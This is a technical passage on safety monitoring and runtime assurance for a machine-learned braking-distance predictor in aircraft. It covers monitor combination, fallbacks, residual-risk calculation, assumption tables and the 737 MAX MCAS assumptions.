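Suppose three monitors each catch 90% of violations and give a false alarm on 1% of valid landings, and that their mistakes are independent. The result depends on how many of them must agree:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations caught | False alarms on valid landings |
|---|---|---|
| Any one monitor | 99.9% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

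The two-out-of-three rule only makes sense if all three monitors check the same assumption. If a range rule detects a 15-knot tailwind while the other two monitors check the runway temperature and the aircraft's mass, the tailwind would not trigger those two, and a vote would discard a correct alarm. Monitors of different assumptions therefore need the "any one" rule, and their false alarms add up. An FAA safety argument for runway detection uses a related rule, based on disagreement among three channels.

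*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three measures for this trade-off. Safety gain is the hazard that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful output lost. When Dario and colleagues applied all three of their monitor types to runway images, the monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an availability cost of about 0.3. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) found that some monitors scored well individually but did little for the safety of the whole drone.

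### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the combination of a monitor and the response it triggers. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, divides it into four parts. Input assurance supplies trusted data, the monitor checks for violations, the switch selects which output to use, and the fallback takes over when the monitor rejects the main function.

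The F-16 fighter has such a system, called Auto GCAS, for avoiding collisions with the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It was monitoring a human pilot, but the same arrangement can protect a neural network.

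Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor work in all foreseeable operating conditions and that whatever disables the main function not also disable the monitor. They recommend the same for the fallback, and engineers must also verify that it works from any state in which it might take over. These conditions are difficult to meet for the braking surrogate. If the crew enter "wet" for a runway covered in slush, the surrogate, the monitor and the fallback all receive the same wrong value.

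The switch must select exactly one output at a time, and changing between outputs must not cause new problems. If a monitor's score hovers around its threshold during an approach, an unlatched switch returns to the surrogate each time the alarm clears, so the displayed braking distance could jump back and forth. A latched switch keeps the fallback until a separate condition is met. It could, for example, hold the longer distance for the rest of the approach.

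The response must also come early enough to work. Auto GCAS can delay its manoeuvre until just before it would be too late. For a landing, the equivalent limit is the last point at which the crew can safely abandon the approach. If an alarm comes after they have committed to stopping, it can prompt harder braking, but they have only the remaining runway in which to stop.

### Fallbacks for braking distance

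One possible fallback is a table of distances calculated in advance with the reference model. With steps of 2 tonnes for mass, 5 knots for airspeed and wind, and 1% for slope, plus the six surface states and three braking settings, the table would take about 71,000 entries, or 285 kilobytes, to cover the ranges the surrogate needs. The software rounds each input towards the longer distance, so if the reference model is monotonic, the table never gives a shorter distance than the model would.

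Rounding makes the table less accurate than the surrogate. An aircraft just over 51 tonnes, flying just over 130 knots with a tailwind just over 5 knots, counts as 53 tonnes, 135 knots and a 10-knot tailwind. By the simple energy formula, its calculated stopping distance rises by about 20%, from 1,300 metres to 1,560, and rounding the slope can add more. On a 1,500-metre runway, the table would rule out a landing even though the reference model shows the aircraft could stop.

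*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a conventional fallback covers every input, engineers may reasonably ask why they need the learned component. Here, the learned component is used for its accuracy. In collision avoidance, networks are used to save memory, and the tables correct them where they fail. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) found that networks often matched the full table well on average, but agreed with it in only 57% to 70% of states that required an avoiding manoeuvre. In an earlier version of Safety Nets described by Christensen and colleagues, the networks took up 122 to 218 megabytes, while the stored corrections needed at most 162 kilobytes.

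A second option is to keep the surrogate's output and add a fixed margin, such as 200 metres. This is simple, but the margin must cover the surrogate's largest possible error. If the surrogate underestimates by 400 metres on slush, the corrected distance is still 200 metres too short. When a monitor detects an unfamiliar input, engineers usually have no evidence about the size of the error, so they have no basis for choosing the margin.

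Margins work better when the doubt concerns one input with a known worst value. Suppose one source gives a 5-knot headwind and another a 5-knot tailwind. Assuming the tailwind covers both possibilities and, at an airspeed of 130 knots, makes the predicted distance about 17% longer than assuming the headwind would. Fenn and colleagues discuss a similar proposal for self-driving cars, in which software replaces an uncertain estimate, such as tyre grip, with a worst-case value. The proposal also allows smaller margins in situations that seem less risky. They consider such reductions unlikely to be acceptable in aviation, especially for critical functions, because safety margins exist partly to cover conditions that nobody foresaw. An alarm may therefore justify increasing a margin, but the system should not reduce a margin just because there is no alarm.

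The third option is to withdraw the distance and alert the crew, who can use the figure they calculated before the approach, ask for a new runway report or go around.

| Response | Distance shown for a 1,300-metre landing | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative table | Up to about 1,560 metres, before rounding the slope | The network may be wrong but the inputs are sound | Copies errors in the inputs and the reference model |
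| Fixed margin | About 1,500 metres | Engineers know the largest likely error | May be too small for an unfamiliar input |
| Alert to the crew | None | The inputs themselves are in doubt | Takes time and attention during the approach |

The choice between the table and an alert depends on which assumption has failed. The jammed-flap landing, at 45 tonnes and 140 knots, is within the table's range even if the surrogate's training data contained nothing like it, so the table is a good fallback if the reference model is accurate for jammed flaps. If the crew's wind entry disagrees with the sensors and nobody can bound the error, an alert is better because the table would use the same doubtful wind. When both alarms occur together, the one about the inputs should take priority.

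A taxiing aircraft can also slow down. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested two fallbacks for a network that steers by camera. One steered by simulated satellite position and heading, and the other reduced speed when a detector predicted failure. In two examples where the network alone steered the aircraft off the runway, slowing down kept it on. Reducing speed is not an available fallback for landing, because an aircraft on approach can't slow down much without stalling.

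### Combining confidence instead of alarms

A yes-or-no alarm does not show how doubtful an assumption is. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses monitors that estimate the probability that an assumption holds. Engineers first prove that the system is safe under stated assumptions, then build a monitor for each assumption and combine the monitors' estimates into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

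The assumptions have to be sufficient, meaning the proof succeeds whenever they hold. They should also be safety-relevant, meaning the system is unlikely to stay safe when they fail. The researchers need the second property because they use the combined confidence to predict safety. If most violations are harmless, low confidence in the assumptions is poor evidence of danger.

They define safety relevance with two limits. When the real system behaves in a way that the engineers' model does not include, the chance that it is nevertheless safe is at most *e*₁. When behaviour fits the model but breaks the assumptions, the chance of safety is at most *e*₂. Together these give

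Probability(safe | the model or the assumptions have failed) ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂.

This is an upper limit on the chance that a violation is safe, so a small value means that violations are usually dangerous. Cautious aviation limits often give a large value. Suppose the surrogate's ODD stops at a 10-knot tailwind, but 95% of its predictions between 10 and 15 knots would still be overestimates. If those landings were the only violations, *e*₁ + *e*₂ must be at least 0.95. The alarm would correctly show that the guarantee no longer applies, but it would predict underestimates poorly.

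If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the natural way to combine their confidences is to multiply them. With 95% confidence in the runway state and 90% in the wind, the product is about 86%. This treats the assumptions as independent. The researchers also tried a weighted average, which can hide a serious doubt. Equally weighted confidences of 100% and 20% average 60%, while their product is 20%. Squaring the product is more cautious. If either of two independent wind sensors is enough and each has 90% confidence, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%.

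The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that an assumption holds on about 90% of the occasions when its monitor gives 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues proved a lower limit for the product. If the monitors' calibration errors are at most *c*₁ and *c*₂ and the product is *x*, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(*x* − *c*₁) × (*x* − *c*₂),

provided that both factors are positive and certain independence conditions hold. With calibration errors of 0.05, a combined confidence of 99% guarantees only about 88%. This is far too weak to support aircraft probability targets by itself.

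The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps and a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay 10 to 50 metres from a pipeline. In each simulation, one monitor checked the system's state and another checked whether its behaviour matched the model. The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every safe case received higher confidence than every unsafe one.

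| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Chance of safety after the assumptions failed | 18% | 6% |
| Score of the state monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score of the behaviour monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Score of the product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average calibration error of the product | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Combining the monitors helped, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. Recalibrating them to penalise overconfidence more heavily made the product cautious for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, where the behaviour monitor's predictions above 90% became less cautious. The researchers suggest using confidence as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety. For the braking surrogate, falling confidence could prompt the crew to check the runway report before any fixed limit is broken.

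### Calculating the remaining risk

Even with monitors and a fallback, some risk remains. Let *a* be the chance of a dangerous underestimate while the assumptions hold, *v* the chance of a violation, *m* the chance that the monitors miss it, and *d* the chance of a dangerous underestimate when they do. If the fallback always works, the remaining risk per landing is approximately

*R* = *a* + *v* × *m* × *d*.

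In the earlier example, the target for dangerous underestimates was 2 × 10⁻⁵ per two-hour flight, and one underestimate in 100 was dangerous. With the Airbus limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴, *a* is therefore 4 × 10⁻⁶. The other values in the table are illustrative.

| Case | *v* | *m* | *d* | Remaining risk | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | About 5 times too high |
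| Monitor misses 10% of violations | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Met |
| Monitor misses 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Met |
| Violations ten times as common | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | About 5 times too high |
| Half of missed violations are dangerous | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Nearly 3 times too high |
| All missed violations are dangerous | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | About 5 times too high |

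The last two rows show what happens when the monitor and the surrogate fail together. Suppose 1,000 violations include 100 that cause a dangerous underestimate, and the monitor misses 100 of the 1,000. If its misses are unrelated to the surrogate's errors, about 10 of them are dangerous. But if it misses the 100 dangerous violations, all of the danger remains, even though the monitor still catches 90% of violations. Multiplying the two average rates would then understate this part of the risk tenfold.

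Shared data and shared inputs make such overlap likely. From a mislabelled runway record, the surrogate can learn the wrong distance and the monitor can learn to treat the condition as familiar. Adding monitors does not solve this if they share a weakness. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of violations together miss 1%. But if half of each monitor's misses come from wrong crew entries that neither can detect, together they miss at least 5%.

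Engineers can measure how often the surrogate makes a dangerous underestimate and the monitor gives no alarm. They create inputs that violate the assumptions, run the surrogate and the reference model on each, and count these failures. If about 300 independent examples produce no such failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that it happens in fewer than 1% of violations of the kinds they created, provided the reference model is accurate for those inputs.

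The formula also leaves out failures of the fallback. If the table gives a dangerously short distance for 1% of the violations that the monitor catches, this adds 9 × 10⁻⁶ and raises the second row to 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, which misses the target. A changed mix of landings also adds risk by raising *a*. Under the earlier bound, a move from 5% to 40% wet landings could raise *a* eightfold to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, even if every single-input monitor worked perfectly.

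### The cost of rejecting a good prediction

False alarms can also cause harm. In the example above, a monitor that misses 10% of violations reduces the risk by 9 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. If it also gives false alarms on 1% of landings, the benefit disappears if about one in 110 false alarms leads to an equally serious event. With false alarms on 0.1% of landings, about one in 11 would have to lead to such an event to cancel the benefit.

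Most false alarms on a long runway would do little harm, because even the conservative table would show enough room. But if an aircraft is low on fuel and has only short runways within reach, the crew can't postpone the landing for long, and withdrawing a good prediction may leave them without the best basis for choosing between runways. It would be safer to keep the prediction on the display, clearly marked as unverified, beside the table's conservative figure.

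Evidence from robotics also favours gentle responses. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. For the two strongest combinations of model and task, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Monitoring was more useful for deliberately weakened robots. One type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where the robot failed 34% of the time. These costs do not transfer directly to aircraft, but designers of an aircraft monitor also have to justify its interventions when the function it protects rarely fails.

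The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can switch it off. To define an unnecessary intervention, researchers asked pilots to dive towards the ground and begin a recovery when they felt they had to. They decided that an intervention was not unnecessary if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off. Brat and Pai suggest that more critical monitors may justify more false alarms, but that holds only if crews continue to use them.

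### How much assurance the monitor needs

Runtime assurance appeals to developers partly because it can reduce the assurance required of the complex function. Fenn and colleagues describe a conventional arrangement in which the monitor and fallback meet DAL A, the most demanding level, while the complex function meets only DAL C. Engineers can claim this reduction only once in a design. They must also show that the monitor detects every failure of the complex function in all operating conditions, and that no such failure can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can show that a monitor detects every failure of a neural network.

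Authorities and industry bodies also differ on how much development assurance a monitor can replace. ASTM F3269-21, an industry standard for runtime assurance, supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but warns against using it to compensate for poor design. Brat and Pai do not relax the requirements on the function. They want the monitor's assurance level to match the severity of the worst outcome it must prevent and to be at least as high as the function's.

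A learned monitor makes this harder because it depends on its own training data. If engineers accept a less rigorously assured network because an autoencoder that checks images protects it, they need strong evidence for the autoencoder, and gathering it raises the same problems as for the original network. The first edition of the joint industry standard stops at level C, so it could apply to a learned monitor for a level C braking function but not to one that must meet level A.

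If the monitor and the learned function use the same software to convert units and rescale inputs, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor, because a single error in it, such as a reversed wind sign, could corrupt both. Giving the monitor its own path from the sensors avoids this shared dependency but adds more software to verify.

Engineers can limit the problem by relying on simple, verifiable rules and a conservative table for the protection the safety argument requires. The learned monitor can still provide extra warnings, but engineers would set *m* in the risk formula using only the violations the simple rules catch. They would also have to count the learned monitor's false alarms, because crews would respond to those too.

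## What an assumption table contains and how it is kept current

The risk estimate for the braking surrogate depends on figures from several people. A data engineer estimates how often runways will be wet, an equipment supplier states how accurate the aircraft's mass figure is, and a safety engineer predicts how crews will react to an alarm. Each figure may appear only in its author's documents, where the others are unlikely to question it. An assumption table lists the figures together, with the evidence for each, how it is checked, and the response if the check fails.

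### Current practice in aircraft development

Aircraft developers already keep lists of assumptions. Two industry guides from SAE, *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023), shape how they do it. The FAA recognises these guides' methods as valid when companies apply them correctly (advisory circular *AC 25.1309-1B*, August 2024), but companies may use other methods.

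*How to Manage Assumptions in Aircraft System Development* (Balashova, 2023) explains the practice under the previous edition, ARP4754A. ARP4754A defines assumptions as statements, principles or premises offered without proof. Engineers need them because they develop many systems at once, and one team often needs a figure before another team has it. An assumption may concern operations, design, servicing or installation. For example, engineers might assume that two independent power supplies feed a standby instrument.

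Under ARP4754A, engineers must validate an assumption as rigorously as a requirement, by review, analysis or test, and an independent reviewer should challenge it. According to DMD Solutions' *Release of ARP4754B*, the new edition allows more freedom in choosing validation methods.

Balashova recommends a table that lists each assumption with an identifier, the failure condition it affects, a validation method, a status and the validation records. The status moves from open to in progress to closed. A preliminary safety assessment may contain open assumptions, but the final one may not.

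Closing a row permanently suits an assumption about power supplies, which an engineer can confirm from the design, better than one about an input distribution. An airline's expected share of wet landings, for example, may be correct at approval but wrong a year later, after the airline opens new routes. A row about inputs therefore also needs to specify a check in service, a response if the assumption is violated, and a person responsible for both.

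Under the FAA circular, if a critical assumption cannot be validated in advance, the applicant should build extra conservatism into the analysis or design, or show that the conclusion does not depend on the assumption. Service data can later justify relaxing the conservatism, for instance by allowing longer intervals between checks.

The circular also limits how much credit an applicant can take for rare conditions. The applicant should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition the aircraft is designed for. To use a lower figure, the applicant needs statistically valid data, supporting service experience or a value from the circular's list. If the FAA treated a wet runway as such a condition, the surrogate would have to meet its target as though every runway were wet.

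The earlier risk calculation spread a target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour over a two-hour flight, which allowed 2 × 10⁻⁵ per landing. But for a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA tells applicants to calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, whatever the flight's length. This halves the limit to 10⁻⁵ per landing. The design whose monitor misses 1% of violations still meets the target, with a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the one whose monitor misses 10% no longer does, because its risk is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

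### Assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN has separate symbols for claims, the reasoning between them, evidence, context and assumptions. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes its definition in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for a drawing tool, defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard, which makes another such tool, adds that an assumption can mark uncertainty or a claim that another party has to settle. If an assumption is false, every claim that relies on it loses support.

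Writers sometimes put assumptions under context instead. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, Graydon (2014) discusses an example from the first edition of the standard where the context for a claim about a failure rate is "System has no common mode failures". The standard's editors say this statement belongs in an assumption. Graydon also shows that readers can understand a context symbol in several ways. If the symbol names a system definition, one reader may take it as a claim that the system in operation matches the definition, and another may take it as a pointer to a document.

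The same confusion could arise with the surrogate if an engineer attaches "ODD, issue 3" as context to the claim that the surrogate overestimates on at least 99.96% of landings. The safety team may think that someone has promised to keep flights inside the ODD, when the engineer only meant to show where to find the document. A clearer diagram would cite the document as context and add an assumption that every input received in flight lies inside the ODD. Readers can then use the assumption's identifier to find its row in the table.

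### A table for the braking surrogate

The table below adapts Balashova's format, which is for aircraft systems in general, to the six kinds of assumption behind the braking surrogate. The table is illustrative, and its limits are invented.

| Kind | Assumption in testable form | Claim that uses it | Evidence before service | Check in service | Response to a violation | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
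| Range | Every input is within its ODD limit, such as a tailwind of at most 10 knots | The guarantee covers this landing | Calibration data that reach every limit | Range rule on every approach | Withdraw the distance and alert the crew | Avionics supplier |
| Combinations | Approach speed is within 5 knots of the speed required for the mass | The guarantee covers this landing | Examples in all 270,000 cells of the ODD | Rule that compares speed with mass | Show the distance from the conservative table | Surrogate developer |
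| Mix | At most 11% of landings in any three months are on wet runways | At most one dangerous underestimate in 100,000 landings | Weather records for every runway on the schedule | Monthly count by surface state | Use the conservative table on wet runways and recalibrate | Airline and manufacturer |
| Reference model | Every full-braking landing stops within the reference distance for its conditions | A distance that is safe for the reference model is safe for the aircraft | Braking tests on each surface | Comparison of measured and calculated distances | Add a margin for that surface | Aircraft manufacturer |
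| Delivered inputs | The entered wind is within 5 knots of the measured wind | The network receives the actual conditions | Tests of signs and units from sensor to network | Comparison of the two winds on every approach | Withdraw the distance and alert the crew | Avionics supplier |
| Unchanged aircraft | Every tyre has at least 2 millimetres of tread | The brakes provide the force that the reference model uses | Braking tests with worn tyres | None in flight; daily inspection | Replace the tyre before the next flight | Airline maintenance |

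A real table would have many rows of each kind. For example, the delivered inputs also include mass, speed and surface state, and each needs its own tolerance.

### From vague wording to a limit that can fail

The mix row should say that service resembles the calibration data, because the Airbus guarantee comes from those data. It should also name a fleet, a period and a difference that would matter, so that an observation could contradict it. The entry "the training data are representative of operations" names the wrong dataset and is too vague to test.

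The 11% limit on wet landings comes from the safety target, which allows 10⁻⁵ dangerous underestimates per landing. Violations that the monitor misses account for 10⁻⁶ if it misses 1% of them, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁶ for ordinary landings. If ordinary landings have the same mix as the calibration data, the guarantee limits their dangerous underestimates to 4 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. Wet landings may therefore become at most 2.25 times as common as in the calibration data. They made up 5% of those data, so the limit is 11.25%, rounded down in the table. The calculation assumes that wet landings keep the same mix of masses, speeds and winds.

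In full, the row might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BRAKE_SSA_A_03 |
| Assumption | At most 11% of the fleet's landings in any three months are on wet runways |
| Failure condition affected | Displayed stopping distance is too short, with no warning (major) |
| Claim that uses it | At most one dangerous underestimate in 100,000 landings |
| Evidence before service | Ten years of weather records, weighted by the airline's schedule: 5% wet on average, 8% in the wettest three months |
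| Check in service | Airline counts landings by surface state each month; engineers receive a warning at 9% |
| Response | At 9%, engineers prepare a new calibration set; at 11%, the aircraft uses the conservative table on wet runways |
| Responsible | Airline for the counts, manufacturer for the comparison and recalibration |
| Relies on | Correct surface-state entries by the crew |
| Status | Closed for the current schedule; reopens when routes change |

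An airline with 1,000 landings a day makes about 90,000 in three months and can count all of them, so the check needs no statistical test. The airline can also calculate the expected share for a new schedule before flying it.

Engineers could make this row unnecessary by collecting a separate calibration set for each of the six surface states and raising each state's predictions by the largest underestimate in its own set. By the earlier formula, limiting the probability of an underestimate to 9 × 10⁻⁴ in every state, with the same δ of 10⁻⁹, requires about 23,000 examples per state (20.7 / 0.0009). Six states require 138,000 examples, fewer than the 181,000 in the Airbus calibration set. The chance that at least one of the six limits is wrong rises to at most six in a billion. The airline's mix of surfaces would no longer matter, which would also satisfy the FAA's rule about assuming a probability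 of 1. The mix of masses, winds and braking settings within each state would still matter, and a wrong surface-state entry would do more harm because it would select the wrong correction.

### Finding gaps

In the row for the unchanged aircraft, the column for in-service checks lists none during flight, so no onboard monitor will detect a tyre that wears below the limit between inspections. The manufacturer could add conservatism, as the FAA advises, by running the reference model with the grip of a tyre at its wear limit. Normal wear would then never make the calculated distance too short, and the inspection would only have to confirm that no tyre had passed the limit.

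Engineers can find shared weaknesses by grouping rows that use the same signal. The crew's surface-state entry goes to the network, its monitor (the range rule), its fallback (the conservative table) and the monthly count, so a wrong entry gives all four bad data. The range rule and the comparison with mass both use airspeed, and a sensor that reads 2 knots low can pass both checks.

The FAA circular lists failure of a sensor shared by several systems as a possible common cause. Under the circular, applicants should look for any event that could affect both a system and its safeguard. The airport's runway report, sent to the aircraft by data link, could be an independent source for surface state.

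Some assumptions concern equipment that the surrogate's developer did not make. For example, the aircraft's mass comes from the flight management computer. The developer may assume it is correct to within 1 tonne, while the computer's supplier has promised only to within 3 tonnes. For a 60-tonne aircraft, a mass that is 3 tonnes too low makes the calculated distance about 5% too short, or 65 metres in 1,300. Adelard uses assumptions to mark another party's claims, and the accuracy of the mass is such a claim. The row should stay open until the supplier's own safety assessment contains a matching promise.

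### A recorded assumption that was wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle of attack. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. False readings activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

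The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing had assumed about pilots. Boeing expected them to recognise an unintended MCAS command readily and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. They would also trim away the extra control forces immediately and follow memorised procedures. Boeing therefore classed unintended activation in normal flight as major rather than hazardous or catastrophic. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

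Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controls, as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and the pilots responded. But they did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this in service. On the real flights, the same reading also set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

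The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions with how crews responded on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. Each crew responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the previous flight, the captain switched off the electric trim after several MCAS commands, and the crew landed safely. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few commands.

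Boeing's assumption would have filled most columns of an assumption table, because it had a failure condition, supporting guidance and test evidence. But the test conditions were easier than those pilots would face in a real failure, as if engineers had tested the braking surrogate only on dry runways. A single sensor both caused the hazard and set off the alerts that made it harder for the pilots, who were the safeguard, to respond.

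The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They include requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and developing better methods for validating assumptions about pilots. FlightGlobal reported that when EASA proposed its own structured method, it found that most applicants did nothing systematic to show that such assumptions were valid. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2024) has since published a method for predicting crew errors. EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* page lists a report on human considerations in hazard assessment as a draft, with a target date of June 2026.

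The braking table's response column contains the same kind of assumption. "Withdraw the distance and alert the crew" works only if the crew notice the alert and either find another figure or go around in the two minutes before landing. This assumption needs its own row. A simulator test of it should include heavy rain, a late change of wind and any other alerts these might cause, because the conditions that set off the monitor also increase the crew's workload. Under the FAA circular, applicants should verify that crews will recognise an indication and can act in time. According to the circular, numerical estimates of crew error are not feasible, so engineers cannot simply add one to the risk formula. If crews cannot respond reliably, the engineers have to change the task or the system.

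### Updating rows and the claims above them

When a row fails, engineers have to check whether the safety claim that depends on it is still supported. Suppose 14% of an airline's landings in one quarter are on wet runways. Wet landings are then 2.8 times as common as in the calibration data, so the limit on dangerous underestimates rises to 2.8 × 4 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. Including missed violations brings it to 1.22 × 10⁻⁵, and the evidence no longer supports the claim of at most one in 100,000. If the airline uses the conservative table on wet runways, the surrogate handles only the other landings. These can be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as common as in the calibration data, so the evidence supports the claim again, provided the conservative table is itself safe.

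A dynamic assurance case is a safety argument that engineers update during service. It combines written reasoning with quantitative measures of confidence. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) develops these measures for a drone that uses a camera to taxi. A neural network estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centreline. The researchers describe the network's error as a probability distribution and link it to the probability that the aircraft stays within a permitted distance of the centreline. That probability supports the claim that the aircraft follows the centreline. If images from service showed larger errors, engineers could recalculate the probability and check whether the claim still held.

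Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August, do this separately for each kind of operating condition. They divide the ODD into situations, such as a rainy night or a clear day, and keep a record of successes and failures for each. For *r* successes and *s* failures, with their default settings,

estimated success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

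The uncertainty is 1 when there are no data and falls towards zero as data accumulate. The method estimates the overall success rate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs, so when an airline's mix of landings changes, engineers can change the weights and keep the estimate for each situation.

The researchers first simulated 5,000 uses of a component in eight situations, and the estimates approached the true rates. They then tested a network that detects people and vehicles in images from road vehicles. The results for people were:

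| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog. When the researchers weighted the situations and combined them, they got the same overall rate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty.

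An airline's pooled estimate could also look acceptable while the estimate for one runway condition is too high. Suppose the surrogate underestimates on 4 of 20,000 dry landings and 2 of 100 slush landings. The pooled estimate is 7/20,102, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the Airbus limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate for slush alone is 3/102, or 2.9%, so engineers would reopen the row for slush.

Sometimes nobody knows which situation applied. Herd and colleagues then divide the result between the possibilities. If a runway was wet with 80% probability and covered in slush with 20%, an underestimate adds 0.8 of a failure to the wet record and 0.2 to the slush record. This ignores what the failure itself reveals. If the surrogate underestimates on 1% of wet landings and 10% of slush landings, the probability that this runway had slush is

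(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 71%.

The rule therefore assigns too small a share of the failure to the slush record. When the researchers deliberately assigned clear-day results to snow or fog in their test, those situations looked safer than they were.

The estimates also need careful interpretation when failures are rare. The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so about 1,000 landings without an underestimate give an estimated failure rate of one in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that takes about 3,000 such landings. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method never discounts old results, so a long good record could hide a recent decline. An airline would need to pair the method with a test for recent changes.

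A planned change should reopen rows of the assumption table for review before any data arrive. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers may gather data in service and replace one fixed network with another. The new network needs its own evidence, even if it has the same inputs and purpose.

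| Change | Rows to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New network trained with service data | Range, combinations, mix | The old guarantee applies only to the old network |
| New routes | Range, mix | Runway slopes, altitudes and weather may differ |
| New type of tyre or brake | Reference model, unchanged aircraft | The stopping force may differ |
| New flight management software | Delivered inputs | Mass or wind may arrive in a different form |

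### When a full table gives false confidence

A completed table can make weak evidence look settled. A row looks the same whether its evidence came from a year of flight tests or an afternoon's discussion, and once it is marked "closed" people have little reason to check it again. Agogino and colleagues list many kinds of evidence for learned components but leave open how much is enough for a given level of criticality, so reviewers have no agreed standard for deciding when a row is well supported. The table also omits any assumption that nobody thought of.

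One answer is to record the reasons each row might be wrong. In GSN, a defeater is a claim or piece of evidence that challenges part of an argument. It can challenge an assumption, according to a description of the notation by fortiss, a German research institute. Graydon describes a related practice in which engineers list plausible ways a safety argument could fail and explain why each is unlikely or acceptable. For the mix row, a reviewer might write, "Crews sometimes enter 'dry' for a damp runway, so the count of wet landings is too low." The airline can test this by comparing a sample of entries with weather reports. For MCAS, a reviewer could have written that the sensor fault behind an unintended command would also set off other alerts. The simulator test would then have needed to include those alerts.

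Engineers can also violate an assumption on purpose to test its whole row in the table, including whether the responsible person knows what to do. For example, they can reverse the sign of the wind in a test aircraft and see whether the wind comparison detects it, or give the airline's software a month of records with 15% wet landings and see who receives the warning.

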